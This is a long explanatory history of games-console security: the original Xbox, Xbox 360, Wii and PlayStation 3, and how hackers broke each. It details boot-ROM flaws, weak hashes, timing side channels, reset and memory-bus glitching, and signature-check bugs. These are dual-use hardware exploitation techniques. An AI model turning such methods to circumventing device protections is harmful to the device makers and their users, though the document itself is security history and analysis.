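Xboxes with a new motherboard appeared in Australia in August 2002. Their southbridge chip had a revised boot ROM, and Nvidia had to scrap chips it had already made with the old ROM. A company spokesman said that Microsoft had changed its security code "by way of the MIT hacker", meaning Huang.

The change may have cost several million dollars. Nvidia wrote off $21 million of inventory that quarter, and its chief executive attributed $7 million of it to the Xbox, according to Game Developer's *Nvidia Posts Smaller Q2 Profit* (2002). The Register's *Nvidia takes Xbox write-off hit* (2002) interpreted the same $7 million as a sign of weak Xbox sales, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit on the cost of the change. Steil says the companies scrapped thousands of chips. Even if they scrapped 10,000, $7 million would be $700 per chip, far more than a southbridge could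 have cost, so either they scrapped many more or most of the money went on something else.

The new ROM was a better design. It still had only 512 bytes, too few for code to check signatures, so Microsoft put that code in a new program in flash called the flash boot loader. The ROM hashed this program and compared the result with a value fixed in silicon. If they matched, the flash boot loader checked Microsoft's signature on the other critical parts of the flash. This was close to what Huang had recommended, and even an owner who knew every byte of the ROM should still have been unable to run unapproved code.

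Microsoft also changed the RC4 key and altered the southbridge so that the console crashed if the processor reached the top 512 bytes with the ROM switched off. That fixed the MIST flaw and its variant but not the visor flaw.

### Reading the new ROM through a leftover from 1984

The Linux developers read the new ROM without another bus tap by using a feature that IBM had added to its PCs in 1984 to keep older programs working.

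Early PC processors had 20 address lines, numbered 0 to 19, which covered 1 MB of memory. An address just beyond 1 MB wrapped round to the start of memory, and some programs relied on this. The next generation had more lines and did not wrap, so IBM added a circuit that could hold line 20 at zero to imitate the old behaviour. Processor makers later moved the circuit into the processor, and the Xbox's Pentium III still had a pin for it, called A20.

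If an owner connects that pin to ground, the processor treats bit 20 of every address as 0. It normally fetches its first instruction from FFFFFFF0, inside the boot ROM, but with bit 20 cleared it fetches from FFEFFFF0, 1 MB lower. The boot ROM covers only the top 512 bytes of the address range, and the contents of the flash chip repeat throughout the rest of the top 16 MB, so the processor starts in flash and runs the owner's code. Because the boot ROM never runs, it never hides itself. The grounded pin still keeps the ROM's addresses out of reach, so the owner would have to release the pin before the code could copy the ROM out over a slow bus.

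Steil says the project had the new ROM within days of getting a version 1.1 console, and two weeks after that version first appeared. He was probably counting from its arrival in Europe, since Huang dates the work to October 2002, when the British hacker Andy Green examined some of the first units on sale in the UK. Huang's 2003 book mentions only an undisclosed combination of flaws. The project kept the A20 method secret until 2005, when the Xbox 360 was replacing the original Xbox and Microsoft was unlikely to revise the older console again.

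### Two flipped bits

The new design depended on the hash in the ROM. Microsoft had only a few bytes left for it, so it used the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA), which is a cipher and not a hash. Engineers can turn a cipher into a hash by feeding it the data as part of the key. The Xbox used each 64-bit block of the flash boot loader as half of a 128-bit TEA key and the result from the previous block as the other half. It did this twice with different starting values and joined the two results.

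This is safe only if different keys give different results. John Kelsey, Bruce Schneier and David Wagner had shown in 1996 that TEA fails this condition. In each round, TEA adds one 32-bit word of the key to one number and the next word to another, then combines the two sums with ⊕. Flipping the top bit of a word flips only the top bit of its sum, because any carry out of that bit is discarded. If an attacker flips the top bits of both words, both sums change in the same place and ⊕ cancels the changes.

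The same thing happens with 4-bit numbers, where sums wrap round at 16 and the top bit is worth 8. Suppose the key words are 3 and 7, and the cipher adds them to 5 and 6. The sums are 8 and 13, and 8 ⊕ 13 = 5. Flipping both top bits turns the key words into 11 and 15. The sums are now 16 and 21, which wrap round to 0 and 5, and 0 ⊕ 5 is again 5.

An attacker could therefore flip the top bits of two neighbouring words in the flash boot loader without changing its hash. The boot loader began with a jump instruction, which xboxdevwiki's *Exploits* gives as E9 83 01 00 00. Flipping the top bit of the first word changed it to E9 83 01 80 00, which moved the jump's destination from flash to nearly 8 MB up in ordinary memory. The second flipped bit was in the bytes that the jump skipped, so it did not affect the jump. The set-up commands could still write to memory, so an owner could put a program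 at the new destination before the jump.

Franz Lehner, who worked with Green, asked an internet newsgroup about weaknesses in TEA. A reply on Friday 11 October pointed to the 1996 paper, and on Saturday Green posted the idea of redirecting the jump. Huang says that the hackers broke version 1.1 in three days, and that a separate group, Xecuter, did so in about the same time. Nobody had to attack Microsoft's signature method. The Linux developers did not need the TEA flaw for their own software, since visor's method still worked.

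### Modchips and the factory's way in

All these methods required an owner to get altered code into the console. The first Xbox modchips had their own flash memory or changed a few bytes as the console read them. An installer had to solder 31 wires alongside the original flash chip. Most buyers used the modchips to run copied games or home-made software.

Later modchips needed only nine wires, because they used a connection that Microsoft had included for use in its factory. Microsoft fitted blank flash chips to its motherboards, which was cheaper than programming them beforehand. When a console was first turned on, the southbridge checked for an external memory chip on the LPC bus, a narrow PC bus for slow devices. The console started from that chip and copied the software into its own flash. Every Xbox sold to the public could still start from an external chip if its flash chip appeared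 blank, and an installer could make it appear blank by grounding one of the flash chip's data lines.

The LPC bus was an industry standard, so suitable memory chips were already on sale. Green published a design using a $2.50 chip and put the total cost of building it at $4. Another maker replaced the soldered wires with spring-loaded pins that pressed against the board. Companies could reduce their legal risk by selling such devices blank and leaving buyers to load the software.

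Microsoft removed some of the LPC connections in later consoles, but it could not remove the bus while the factory relied on it. In 2004 it switched to memory chips that arrived already programmed and could not be rewritten. The factory no longer needed the LPC bus, but Microsoft kept the same southbridge chip to save money, and that chip would still start from an external memory. Modchip makers could still reach the bus elsewhere on the board, though this made installation somewhat harder.

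### Cost, haste and the size of the ROM

Schneier on Security's *Xbox Security* (2005) called the flaws "kindergarten security mistakes". Schneier had helped publish the weakness in TEA six years before Microsoft used the cipher, and his verdict is fair for the choice of TEA and the use of RC4 as a hash. Steil was no less critical of the result, but he thought most of the mistakes had understandable causes. He sorted them into eight kinds of design mistake, six of implementation and three of policy, and listed saving money first.

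The savings Steil names are the blank flash chips, the cheap memory, the boot ROM's place in the southbridge and the decision not to replace the southbridge a second time. He also blames haste. Microsoft released version 1.1 before visor's flaw was known, and he thought it should have spent two more months checking all of its code first. Every console sold during that delay would have had the old ROM. But the ROM was only 512 bytes, so a careful review need not have taken two months.

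A larger boot ROM would have removed some of these faults but not others. Steil estimated that code to set up the memory and to decrypt and hash the bootloader would have needed at least 2 KB, four times the space Microsoft allowed, and code to check signatures would have needed more.

| Fault | Would a larger ROM have removed it? |
|---|---|
| RC4 used as a hash | Yes, with a sound hash or signature check in the extra space |
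| TEA used as a hash | Yes, for the same reason |
| MIST | Yes, if the set-up code had moved into the ROM and replaced the interpreter |
| Visor | Partly: the address counter would still wrap, but owners would lose their easy way of writing a jump to address 0 |
| A20 | No |
| Key readable on the bus | No |
| Factory start-up from the LPC bus | No |

Even with more space, the engineers might not have added a hash, because they apparently believed that RC4 already gave them one. The MIST flaw did not come from a lack of space, since one more instruction could have cleared the seven ignored bits before the comparison. The interpreter already had a similar instruction to limit memory reads. Moving the set-up code into the ROM would also have fixed the flaw permanently, but Microsoft wanted to be able to change that code for later hardware. A signature on the set-up commands would still have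 allowed such changes.

A larger boot ROM would have fixed the A20 flaw only if it had exceeded 1 MB, over 2,000 times its actual size. Grounding the A20 pin lowers the address of the first instruction by 1 MB, and the ROM would have had to cover the new address. A processor without this old feature would have been better, but Microsoft had chosen a standard Pentium III to save money. The key would have crossed the bus even with a larger ROM, but if the signature check had been sound, an owner could have done little with the key beyond reading Microsoft's code.

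A sound check would also have made the factory's LPC connection much less useful, because the console would have rejected unsigned code from an external chip as it would from its own flash. A second new southbridge with the TEA and visor flaws fixed would probably still have left open the A20 method, which Steil discovered and which, by his account, Microsoft did not know about. A modchip maker who found that method could have used an extra wire to the processor to skip the boot ROM and its checks. Steil's claim that such a southbridge would have made modchips "virtually impossible" is therefore doubtful.

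## The Xbox 360 and the reset pulse, 2005–2021

Microsoft released the Xbox 360 in November 2005 with a design that blocked nearly every method owners had used to break into the first Xbox. Hackers found one serious flaw in the console's most protected program, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2007. Hackers spent the next two years finding ways to make updated consoles run the flawed version again. From 2011 they no longer needed the flawed version, because a very short pulse on the processor's reset line could make the console accept a program it should have rejected.

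### What Microsoft changed

IBM designed the Xbox 360's processor specifically for Microsoft, so this time the boot ROM, the keys and the encryption circuits could all go inside it. The new ROM held 32 KB, 64 times as much as the original Xbox's, and had room for code that checks RSA signatures.

Free60, a hobbyist project to run Linux on the console, worked out the start-up sequence. In outline, Free60's *The JTAG / SMC Hack* gives these steps:

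1. The boot ROM reads a program known as CB from the flash chip, decrypts it and checks Microsoft's signature on it.
2. CB starts the main memory, decrypts the next program, CD, and compares its hash with a value stored in CB.
3. CD unpacks the kernel and the hypervisor, and applies any updates.
4. The hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system and limits what it may do, takes control and starts the kernel.

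The signature in step 1 also protects the hash in step 2, because changing the value stored in CB would invalidate the signature. Each CB therefore accepts exactly one CD.

The processor also contained 768 fuses. The factory burned some of them to give each console its own CPU key, which the console used to encrypt its software and its other keys. Others counted updates. An update burned more of these fuses, and the console then refused to start older software whose stored count was too low.

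The processor encrypted code when writing it to memory and decrypted it when reading it back, using a key that changed at every start because it depended partly on a random number. It also kept hashes of the hypervisor in 64 KB of on-chip memory, and locked up if any part of the hypervisor had changed when read back. That memory had no room for other hashes, so the processor encrypted the kernel and games but did not hash them. Ordinary data stayed unencrypted because the graphics chip and the southbridge shared the same memory and could not decrypt its contents.

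| Change | Earlier attack that it closed |
|---|---|
| Boot ROM inside the processor | Recording the ROM on a bus, or forcing a false first instruction onto the wires |
| Signature check in the boot ROM | Writing a new bootloader with an extracted key, or flipping bits that a weak hash misses |
| A CPU key for each console | Reading one console's key and using it on all the others |
| Encrypted memory | Copying the decrypted kernel out of memory |
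| Hashed memory, for the hypervisor | Changing code after the signature check |
| Hypervisor | Running home-made programs by way of a bug in a game |
| Fuses that count updates | Reinstalling old software with a known flaw |

The consoles still shared one secret, the RC4 key in every boot ROM that decrypted CB. By December 2007 hackers were printing it in their instructions. Unlike the first Xbox's key, it only allowed people to read CB, because they could not sign an altered version.

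Microsoft relied on the DVD drive, which other companies made, to recognise genuine discs. In May 2006 a hacker released altered drive software that made the console accept copied games. The copies still carried Microsoft's signatures, which the console continued to check, so the altered software did not let owners run Linux or home-made programs.

### The hypervisor flaw of 2006–2007

A program on the Xbox 360 requests a service from the hypervisor by passing it a number. The hypervisor checks that the number is below a limit, then uses the number to look up the address of the code for that service in a table.

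The processor works with 64-bit numbers, but the check in system version 4532 covered only the lower 32 bits. If a program passed the hexadecimal number 20000000 0000002A, the hypervisor compared only 0000002A with its limit of 61, accepted the number, and then used all 64 bits for the lookup.

The console's 512 MB of memory needed far fewer than 64 bits of address, so the processor used the upper half of each address to record whether the data there were encrypted or hashed. By setting these extra bits, an attacker could make the hypervisor read its table entry from unencrypted memory, where the attacker had already put a different address. That address pointed to two instructions in the hypervisor that would jump anywhere, including to the attacker's own code.

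The attacker still had to get a program to make the faulty request. The game *King Kong* made this possible because its disc held small graphics programs, called shaders, that Microsoft had not signed. The graphics chip could write to main memory, so an altered shader could overwrite the saved state of a paused task. When the kernel resumed that task, it made the request with the attacker's number. The altered DVD drive software let an owner run a copy of the disc with this shader on it.

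The anonymous discoverer gave the dates in an advisory that forahobby reposted as *Xbox360 Hypervisor Vulnerability* (2007). Version 4532 came out on 31 October 2006, and the discoverer had unsigned code running in the hypervisor by 16 November. Microsoft learned the details on 3 January 2007 and released a fix six days later. Huang, commenting on the advisory in bunniestudios' *xbox 360 hypervisor privilege escalation vulnerability*, still thought the console's security architects had carried out their design "almost flawlessly".

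Later events mostly support him. The hacker Grimdoomer, who studied the hypervisor for years, considered it one of the most secure pieces of code Microsoft had ever written. He suspected that the 2006 flaw came from a fault in the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code. In 2025 Grimdoomer broke the console with software alone by changing encrypted memory that had no hash, as icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* explains. The first version, Bad Update, worked about 35 per cent of the time, could take 20 minutes or more, and lasted only until the console was turned off. Dubey (2025), in *Xbox 360 jailbreak gets easier with Bad Update 1.2*, reported an 80 per cent success rate for a later version. Grimdoomer's next release, Peer Pressure, survives a restart, according to Rob (2026) in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years*.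 But it needs a mechanical hard disk and does not work on the last two motherboard designs.

### Guessing a hash one byte at a time

After Microsoft's fix, most owners could not exploit the flaw, because it existed only in version 4532 and its successor 4548, and the fuses stopped an updated console from going back. An owner who knew the console's CPU key could choose which version to run, but the only known way to read the key was to exploit the flaw.

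Free60's *Timing Attack* describes how a hacker called arnezami got around the burned fuses in 2007. Every console could still use its original 2005 software, version 1888, as a base for updates. The flash chip stored an update count for this version and a 16-byte hash that CB used to check the count. An owner could raise the count to match the burned fuses, but could not calculate the new hash without the CPU key.

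CB compared the stored hash with the correct one byte by byte and stopped at the first wrong byte. If the first byte was right, the comparison took about 2.2 milliseconds longer, a difference that home-made equipment could measure.

An attacker could therefore find the hash as follows:

1. Set all 16 bytes to zero, start the console and measure how long it takes to reject the hash.
2. Try other values for the first byte until the rejection comes about 2,200 microseconds later. That value is correct.
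3. Keep that byte and do the same with the second, and so on until the console starts.

Each byte has 256 possible values, so the search takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries, and about half that on average. Without the time difference, an attacker would have to guess all 16 bytes at once, which could take up to 256^16 = 2^128 tries. A bicycle lock with four dials has the same weakness if each dial clicks at the right digit, because a thief then needs at most 40 tries instead of 10,000.

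Another hacker, robinsod, built the measuring equipment. A modchip rewrote the hash in the flash chip for each guess. Each guess took about two seconds, so 2,048 guesses would take 68 minutes, close to the 70 minutes that Free60 gives as normal. Guessing the whole hash at once would take about 10^31 years on average at the same speed.

Once version 1888 was running, the owner could install version 4532 from a Microsoft update disc, start the altered *King Kong* disc, load Linux and read the CPU key from the fuses. With that key, the owner could move between versions at will.

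The simple fix was to compare all 16 bytes every time, so that the comparison took equally long wherever the mistake was. Microsoft did this in the CB of newer consoles, but existing consoles kept the old CB for a while. Arnezami at first thought Microsoft could never fix those consoles, until a hacker called tmbinc pointed out that an update could replace CB and burn a fuse to block the old one. Microsoft's autumn 2007 update neither replaced CB nor burned a fuse to block it.

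### The JTAG/SMC attack of 2009

By 2009 hackers had found a much quicker way to exploit the 2006 flaw, and it worked on consoles immune to the timing attack. The method started home-made software in under five seconds, without a game disc.

To run the old version, owners used a setting left over from the factory. CB normally checked data that tied the software to one console, but it skipped this check if the data were all zeros. In this mode, newer versions of CD also installed an update whose own data were zeros, no matter how many update fuses the console had burned. An owner could therefore start version 4532 on a fully updated console.

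Hackers needed the matching CD for each newer CB, but they couldn't decrypt the newer CDs. They could read the newer CBs and saw that the main change was the repaired comparison. They made the same change to an older CD and calculated the hash of the result. It matched the value that the new CB stored to keep out altered programs, so they knew they had reconstructed Microsoft's program exactly.

The hackers then needed a way to put their data into memory without *King Kong*. A small controller in the southbridge, the SMC, manages power, fans and buttons, and stays on while the console is plugged in. It could make the flash chip's controller copy data straight into memory, but could not set the destination. The graphics chip's JTAG debug port could set the destination, but CB switched that port off before the kernel started. So they set the destination through the debug port early in the start-up,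 then had the SMC trigger the copy once the kernel was running. To use this method, an owner had to rewrite the flash chip and connect three points on the motherboard.

Microsoft closed this route in the summer of 2009 with an update that blocked the old CBs. Versions with the flawed hypervisor would no longer start, and the hypervisor in current versions had no known flaw.

### A pulse too short to reset the processor

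Tmbinc had said that the Xbox 360 was secure against software attacks, but that Microsoft had not designed it to withstand certain hardware attacks, including glitching. In 2011, two hackers called GliGli and Tiros confirmed this with a method that became known as the Reset Glitch Hack.

A processor has a reset line that returns it to its starting state. The signal normally lasts long enough for every part of the chip to respond. GliGli found that an extremely short pulse, sent while the processor was running slowly, did not reset it. The processor kept running the program but got an instruction wrong. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, which contains GliGli's account, says the pulse was very good at making a comparison of two hashes report no difference.

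A later study, Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*, explains why. The console's comparison routine returned 0 if two hashes matched and another number if they did not. CB then copied the result from one register, a small store inside the processor, to another, and continued if it was 0. In the study's experiments, a pulse could not change the check for 0 or the jump that followed, but it could disrupt the copying instruction and leave a 0 in the register. CB then continued even though the hashes did not match.

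| | Result of the comparison | Value tested | What the console does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 0 | 0 | Continues |
| Altered program | Not 0 | Not 0 | Stops |
| Altered program, with a glitch | Not 0 | 0 | Continues |

The console used zero to signal a match, which was unlucky because this glitch also produced zero. If a match had required a long, unusual number, the same pulse would have made the console stop. An attacker might still have found another instruction to disturb. Positive Labs identified one that set how much data to read from flash, where a glitch could make the console overwrite its running code with the attacker's.

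The processor had to be slow because the pulse had to arrive at the right instruction. Its speed can be estimated from a test point on the motherboard, which carried a 200 MHz signal when the processor ran at its full 3.2 GHz, sixteen times as fast. During start-up the signal was 66.6 MHz, so the processor must have been running at about 1.07 GHz, or one cycle every 0.94 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The modchip measured time in steps of about 21 nanoseconds, or some 22 processor cycles, so it could not have aimed at a single cycle.

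The earlier model, the Fat, had a line called CPU_PLL_BYPASS that switched off the circuit multiplying the processor's clock. When this line was active, the frequency at the test point fell by a factor of 128, to 520 kHz. Each processor cycle then lasted about 120 nanoseconds, nearly six of the modchip's steps, so the 100-nanosecond pulse was shorter than a single cycle.

Finding the right moment took some experimentation. The Xbox 360 showed its progress as a changing number on a set of debug pins, so an attacker could see when the comparison started. GliGli measured how long the comparison lasted, sent pulses at random moments within that time until one worked, then tried many more close to that moment. The success rate followed a bell-shaped curve, and the average of 20 or 30 successful timings gave its peak. On Fat consoles, the peak was often about 62 per cent of the way through the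 comparison.

Even a well-timed pulse worked only about one time in four. The success rate also seemed to depend on the hash of the altered program, for reasons GliGli did not know. But after a failure, the console could restart and try again. At 25 per cent a try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94 per cent. An unmodified Xbox 360 stopped after five failed starts and showed its red warning lights, so the hackers changed the SMC's software to restart it indefinitely. Most Fat consoles started in under 30 seconds.

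### Why the glitch targets a hash

By 2011 Microsoft was selling a redesigned console, the Slim, which split CB into two parts. The sequence became:

| Program | Program that checks it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| CB_A | Boot ROM | RSA signature |
| CB_B | CB_A | Hash |
| CD | CB_B | Hash |

On a Slim, the hackers left CB_A as Microsoft had signed it, so it passed the signature check. They replaced CB_B with their own version, which had no checks on anything that followed, and sent the pulse while CB_A compared CB_B's hash. When the pulse made that one comparison wrongly succeed, the console ran their version. They did not need Microsoft's private key or a weakness in RSA.

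On a Fat console, the glitch targeted CB's comparison of CD's hash for the same reason. According to Positive Labs, an earlier target is generally better because each program is encrypted, and reaching a later one requires the keys from all the steps before it.

Encryption was still an obstacle on the Slim, because the key for CB_B depended on the CPU key. But Microsoft had again used RC4, so the hackers could replace any bytes whose original values they knew. They had readable CBs from Fat consoles and guessed, correctly, that CB_B began with the same code. They replaced those few bytes with a tiny program that copied out the CPU key, which let them decrypt the rest of CB_B.

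GliGli called the hack unpatchable on the Slim because CB_A did not check the fuses that block old loaders. Microsoft could write a better CB_A, but an owner could write the old one back to flash, and the boot ROM would accept it because the old CB_A's signature was still valid. Microsoft could change the boot ROM only by making new processors.

GliGli said the purpose was to run free software on hardware GliGli had bought, not to promote piracy. Free60's instructions used a cheap programmable chip, a socket and a few soldered wires.

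### From 3 times slower to 640

The hackers could not find the CPU_PLL_BYPASS line on the Slim's motherboard, so they slowed the processor through HANA, a chip that generated its clock signal and accepted commands over a slow bus that anyone could reach. This method slowed the processor by a factor of only about three. If a Slim started at the same speed as a Fat, each slowed cycle would have lasted about 3 nanoseconds. The modchip's timer now ran twice as fast, but each of its steps still covered three or four processor cycles.

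The method worked, but the console could take several minutes to start. Positive Labs later found another reason for the method's poor results. When the modchip changed HANA's speed while the chip was running, the clock drifted slightly, even with identical settings, so a pulse sent after a fixed delay did not always arrive at the same instruction.

Microsoft later added the split CB to Fat consoles in an update, and hackers switched to the weaker slowdown there too. That slowdown remained the usual method for almost six years. The modchip maker Team Xecuter did sell a product that used CPU_PLL_BYPASS on Fat consoles, but cheaper Chinese modchips outsold it.

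The engineer at Positive Labs found nothing published on whether Microsoft had blocked the line, and so tested it on real consoles. The line still slowed the processor by a factor of 128. The only problem was that switching it on too early made the console take far too long to reach the comparison. Switching it on just before the comparison fixed this and made the attack reliable again on Fat consoles.

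In 2021 someone posted detailed circuit diagrams of the Slim online, and the modder Josh Davidson noticed that they showed the missing line. The line had no proper contact pad, but an owner could solder a wire to a tiny plated hole in the board. Using this line slowed the processor by a factor of 640, to about 600 nanoseconds a cycle. To find the timing, the engineer wrote a loader that ran the same check repeatedly, without a restart after every attempt. Slim consoles then started without a noticeable delay.

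| Slowdown | Consoles | Estimated length of one cycle | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 times, through HANA | Slim from 2011, and later Fat | 3 nanoseconds | Up to several minutes |
| 128 times, through CPU_PLL_BYPASS | Fat | 120 nanoseconds | Under 30 seconds in 2011 |
| 640 times, through CPU_PLL_BYPASS | Slim from 2021 | 600 nanoseconds | Almost none |

A larger slowdown clearly helped, but the figures do not isolate its effect, because the HANA method also had the unsteady clock.

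### Glitching without a modchip

With so much time in which to land the pulse, the engineer thought a modchip might be unnecessary. The SMC in the southbridge was already connected to the processor's reset line because it started the processor. Its software was stored in the flash chip, unsigned and protected only by a simple encryption that hackers had long since worked out. An owner could therefore reprogram the SMC, one of Microsoft's own chips, to attack the processor. The altered CB_B skipped a later check that would have detected the change.

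The SMC was a poor timer because it ran at 48 MHz and needed at least four cycles to send a pulse. The pulse therefore lasted at least 83 nanoseconds, four times as long as the one GliGli had used on the Slim. The engineer made up for this by slowing the processor further. HANA could pass on a steady 27 MHz signal from a crystal on the motherboard instead of the usual 100 MHz. The last Slim design had no separate HANA chip, but its southbridge could do the same with a 25 MHz crystal. Together with CPU_PLL_BYPASS, the slower signal should slow a Slim by roughly 2,400 to 2,600 times and a Fat by about 470. This was still not enough on the Fat, so the engineer also ran the SMC at twice its normal speed.

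At each start the reprogrammed SMC goes through these steps:

1. It waits until CB_A has finished reading the flash chip, then switches the processor to the crystal's clock.
2. Shortly before the comparison, it switches on CPU_PLL_BYPASS.
3. When the debug pins show that the comparison has begun, it counts out a fixed delay, about 145 milliseconds in the published code, and sends the reset pulse.
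4. It returns the processor to normal speed and waits about 10 milliseconds for a signal from the altered program. If none comes, it restarts the console.

During the count the SMC could do no other work, because any interruption would have spoiled the timing. The engineer shortened the wait by replacing CB_B with a very small program, which took less time to hash. The program was 1,024 bytes long, of which only 144 were code, and all it did was load the real CB_B without checking it. The console could then make about one attempt a second.

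This version, RGH3, needs two soldered wires and, on most boards, one or two resistors. Most Slims start at once and Fats within a few seconds. RGH3 does not work on the two oldest Fat designs, which usually crash when the processor returns to normal speed. No form of the reset glitch works on Microsoft's last motherboard, Winchester. On the Winchester consoles it sold to the public, Microsoft also disabled CPU_PLL_BYPASS and the debug pins, so an attacker could no longer slow the processor that way or see when the comparison began.

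## The Wii and the PlayStation 3, 2006–2011

Nintendo and Sony both released new consoles in November 2006, a year after the Xbox 360. Hackers attacked each console through the wires between the processor and the memory, using tweezers on Nintendo's Wii and a 40-nanosecond pulse on Sony's PlayStation 3. Neither attack was enough on its own, and hackers gained most of their remaining access through a mistake each company made with digital signatures. Sony's mistake let them calculate private keys that had never been in the console.

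### Reading the Wii's memory with tweezers

The Wii has one processor for games and a smaller one, inside the graphics chip, for security. The smaller one decrypts software, checks signatures and limits how much memory the game processor can use. In *Console Hacking 2008*, marcan and bushing (2008), who belonged to the group that broke this system, describe it as pretty secure in theory.

The Wii could also run games for Nintendo's previous console, the GameCube. Those games had no signatures, so Nintendo let programs in GameCube mode use only the first 16 MB of a 64 MB block of memory. A hardware register blocked the rest. But the console always started in its normal mode before restarting in GameCube mode, and it did not clear the other 48 MB in between, so the security processor's software and keys were still there, unencrypted.

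The register limited the addresses a program could request, but each address then travelled over exposed wires to the memory chip. The hacker tmbinc bridged some of those wires with tweezers, so a permitted request reached a forbidden part of the memory. Two address bits can select one of four 16 MB quarters. If the register allows only 00 and the tweezers change this to 01, the chip returns data from the second quarter. Owners of the first Xbox had altered an address in a similar way by grounding the A20 pin.

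A home-made GameCube program then read the memory and sent it to a PC through a controller port. According to WiiBrew's *Tweezer Attack*, the 48 MB consisted of 36 MB left by the games processor and 12 MB reserved for the security processor. The tools were cheap, but the method was risky. In *Even More NAND Flash Hax* (2008), the hacker bushing mentions ruining a Wii while trying to repeat it.

### What the keys opened

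The most useful key was the common key, a secret shared by every console. Every game came with its own key, encrypted under the common key, so anyone with the common key could decrypt Nintendo's games and system software. Other keys differed from console to console. One encrypted the flash memory and another signed saved games.

None of them could sign software, because Nintendo used RSA signatures. But the hackers could now read the code that checked signatures, and they found a mistake in it.

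The Wii recovered the signed hash from the signature and compared it with the hash of the software. Nintendo's programmers used strncmp, a standard routine for comparing text in the C programming language. C marks the end of text with a zero byte, so strncmp stops there and reports a match if everything before it was the same. A hash can contain a zero byte anywhere, so strncmp could report a match after comparing only part of the two hashes.

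An attacker could therefore submit a signature made entirely of zeros. RSA raises the signature to a power and takes a remainder, and zero raised to any power is zero, so the recovered hash was all zeros too.

| | First bytes | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hash recovered from the zero signature | 00 00 00 | |
| Hash of an altered program | 9E 41 7B | No match, because the first bytes differ |
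| Hash after a few more changes to the program | 00 C3 58 | Match, because the comparison stops at the first byte |

About one hash in 256 starts with a zero byte. The attacker only had to keep changing unimportant bytes of the program until its hash did, which takes a PC almost no time. The Wii also ignored the fixed padding that belongs in front of the hash in an RSA signature. Checking the padding properly would have led it to reject a signature made of zeros.

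The hackers got their first program onto an ordinary Wii through a bug in the game *The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess*. They hid code in a save file for the game and signed the file with a console key they had extracted. The bug then caused the game to run the code.

The group first demonstrated unsigned code in December 2007, and Nintendo had fixed the signature check almost everywhere by late October 2008. *Console Hacking 2013* (comex, marcan42 and svenpeter42, 2013) points out that the fix did not stop software that owners had already installed, because the Wii checked signatures at installation and not at launch. The same mistake was in an early part of the start-up code. Each console compared that part with a hash burned in at the factory, so Nintendo could correct it only in new consoles. By the end of 2010 Nintendo had sold about 73 million Wiis, and the hackers estimated that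 30 million of them had the faulty version.

The Wii also shows a limit of per-device keys. In July 2008 bushing released a free program that displayed a console's own keys on the screen, so extracting them took little more than a download. The program installed an altered copy of Nintendo's system software, read the keys and then deleted the copy.

### A pulse on the PlayStation 3's memory bus

Sony at first let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux through an option called OtherOS. A hypervisor ran underneath and kept Linux away from the 3D graphics and from Sony's own software. In September 2009 Sony released a smaller model, the Slim, without OtherOS. At the end of that year George Hotz, already known for breaking the iPhone's locks, announced that he was trying to hack the console, according to Linux Today's *PlayStation 3 hack*. He got in through OtherOS on an older model. The work took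 five weeks, as Martin (2010) reported in *PS3 hacked, public release soon?*

Hotz attacked the page table, a list that links the addresses a program uses to actual places in memory. The hypervisor controls this table, and so decides what Linux can reach. Hotz explained his method in an online chat, which a forum member copied into Kodewerx's *PS3 hacked?* (2010):

1. Linux asks the hypervisor for a block of memory, then fills the page table with entries that give it permission to read and write that block.
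2. Linux releases the block, and the hypervisor starts marking all those entries invalid.
3. Hotz repeatedly presses a button on an FPGA board wired to the memory bus. Each press pulls a line low for 40 nanoseconds. If a pulse arrives at the right time, a write fails to reach memory and an old entry stays valid.
4. Linux asks the hypervisor for a new page table. With luck, the hypervisor puts it in the block that it has recorded as free.
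5. Linux uses the stale entry to alter the new table, and through that table gives itself access to the main one. It can then reach all of the hypervisor's memory.

The processor ran at 3.2 GHz, so the 40-nanosecond pulse lasted 128 cycles. Hotz could time it by hand because it could spoil any one of many similar writes, whereas the pulse used on the Xbox 360 had to disturb one particular instruction. He thought the attack would work even on encrypted memory, which seems right because the old entry was a genuine one that the hypervisor had failed to replace. A hash stored inside the processor, like the one that protected the Xbox 360's hypervisor, would probably have exposed the missing write.

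Hotz could now copy the hypervisor and use hardware that Linux had not been able to access. He did not get Sony's keys, and he could not run home-made software alongside games in the console's normal mode. The keys were in one of the processor's smaller cores, which could run in isolation. In that state it loaded an encrypted program, checked it and closed most of its memory to the rest of the chip. Hotz suspected that the keys might be embedded in hardware. In a statement that a reader posted on Hackaday, someone called iQD argued that the main processor and the hypervisor could not access the isolated core.

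Opinions also differed on how practical the glitch was. The security researcher Nate Lawson, quoted in Threatpost's *Inside the PlayStation 3 Exploit*, thought it could be made quite reliable and might end up in a modchip. *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), by the hacking group fail0verflow, called it academic and really unreliable. Lawson was proved right 15 years later, in 2025, when a developer made the glitch work on the last PlayStation 3 model. The PS3 Developer wiki's *Vulnerabilities* page lists it as impossible to patch because the fault is in the hardware. By January 2026, owners could unlock late models with another memory attack that used a Raspberry Pi Pico, a small hobbyist circuit board, as Time Extension reported in *History In The Making* (2026).

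Sony responded to the original glitch with an April 2010 update that removed OtherOS from existing consoles as well, and owners sued over the removal.

### From a USB dongle to the isolated core

In August 2010 a company began selling PSJailbreak, a USB dongle that let PlayStation 3 owners run copied games and home-made software. The dongle imitated a USB hub with several devices attached. When a device is connected, the console reads a few bytes to learn the length of the device's description, then reads the whole description. The dongle reported a normal length the first time and zero the second, so the console copied nothing but still processed whatever was already in that part of its memory. An earlier fake device had left four chosen bytes there, which the console misread as a description 12,212 bytes long. The console then wrote past the end of the space it had set aside and overwrote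 a pointer, which sent the processor to the dongle's code.

The dongle gave pirates control of the operating system, which they could then change to start games from the hard disk without defeating the hypervisor or the isolated core. Unlike the Xbox 360's hypervisor, the PlayStation 3's did not stop unsigned code from running.

Fail0verflow, which included several of the Wii hackers, used the same USB bug to study the rest of the system. Its members found that they could use the isolated core to decrypt Sony's programs, because it did not check where requests came from. They then broke into the core itself, by a route that iQD had ruled out eleven months earlier. One of the core's programs loaded a list of old software that the console should refuse to run. The program copied this list into its protected memory before checking the signature, and relied on a length written in the list. A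 list with a false length overwrote the program with the hackers' code, which copied out the keys.

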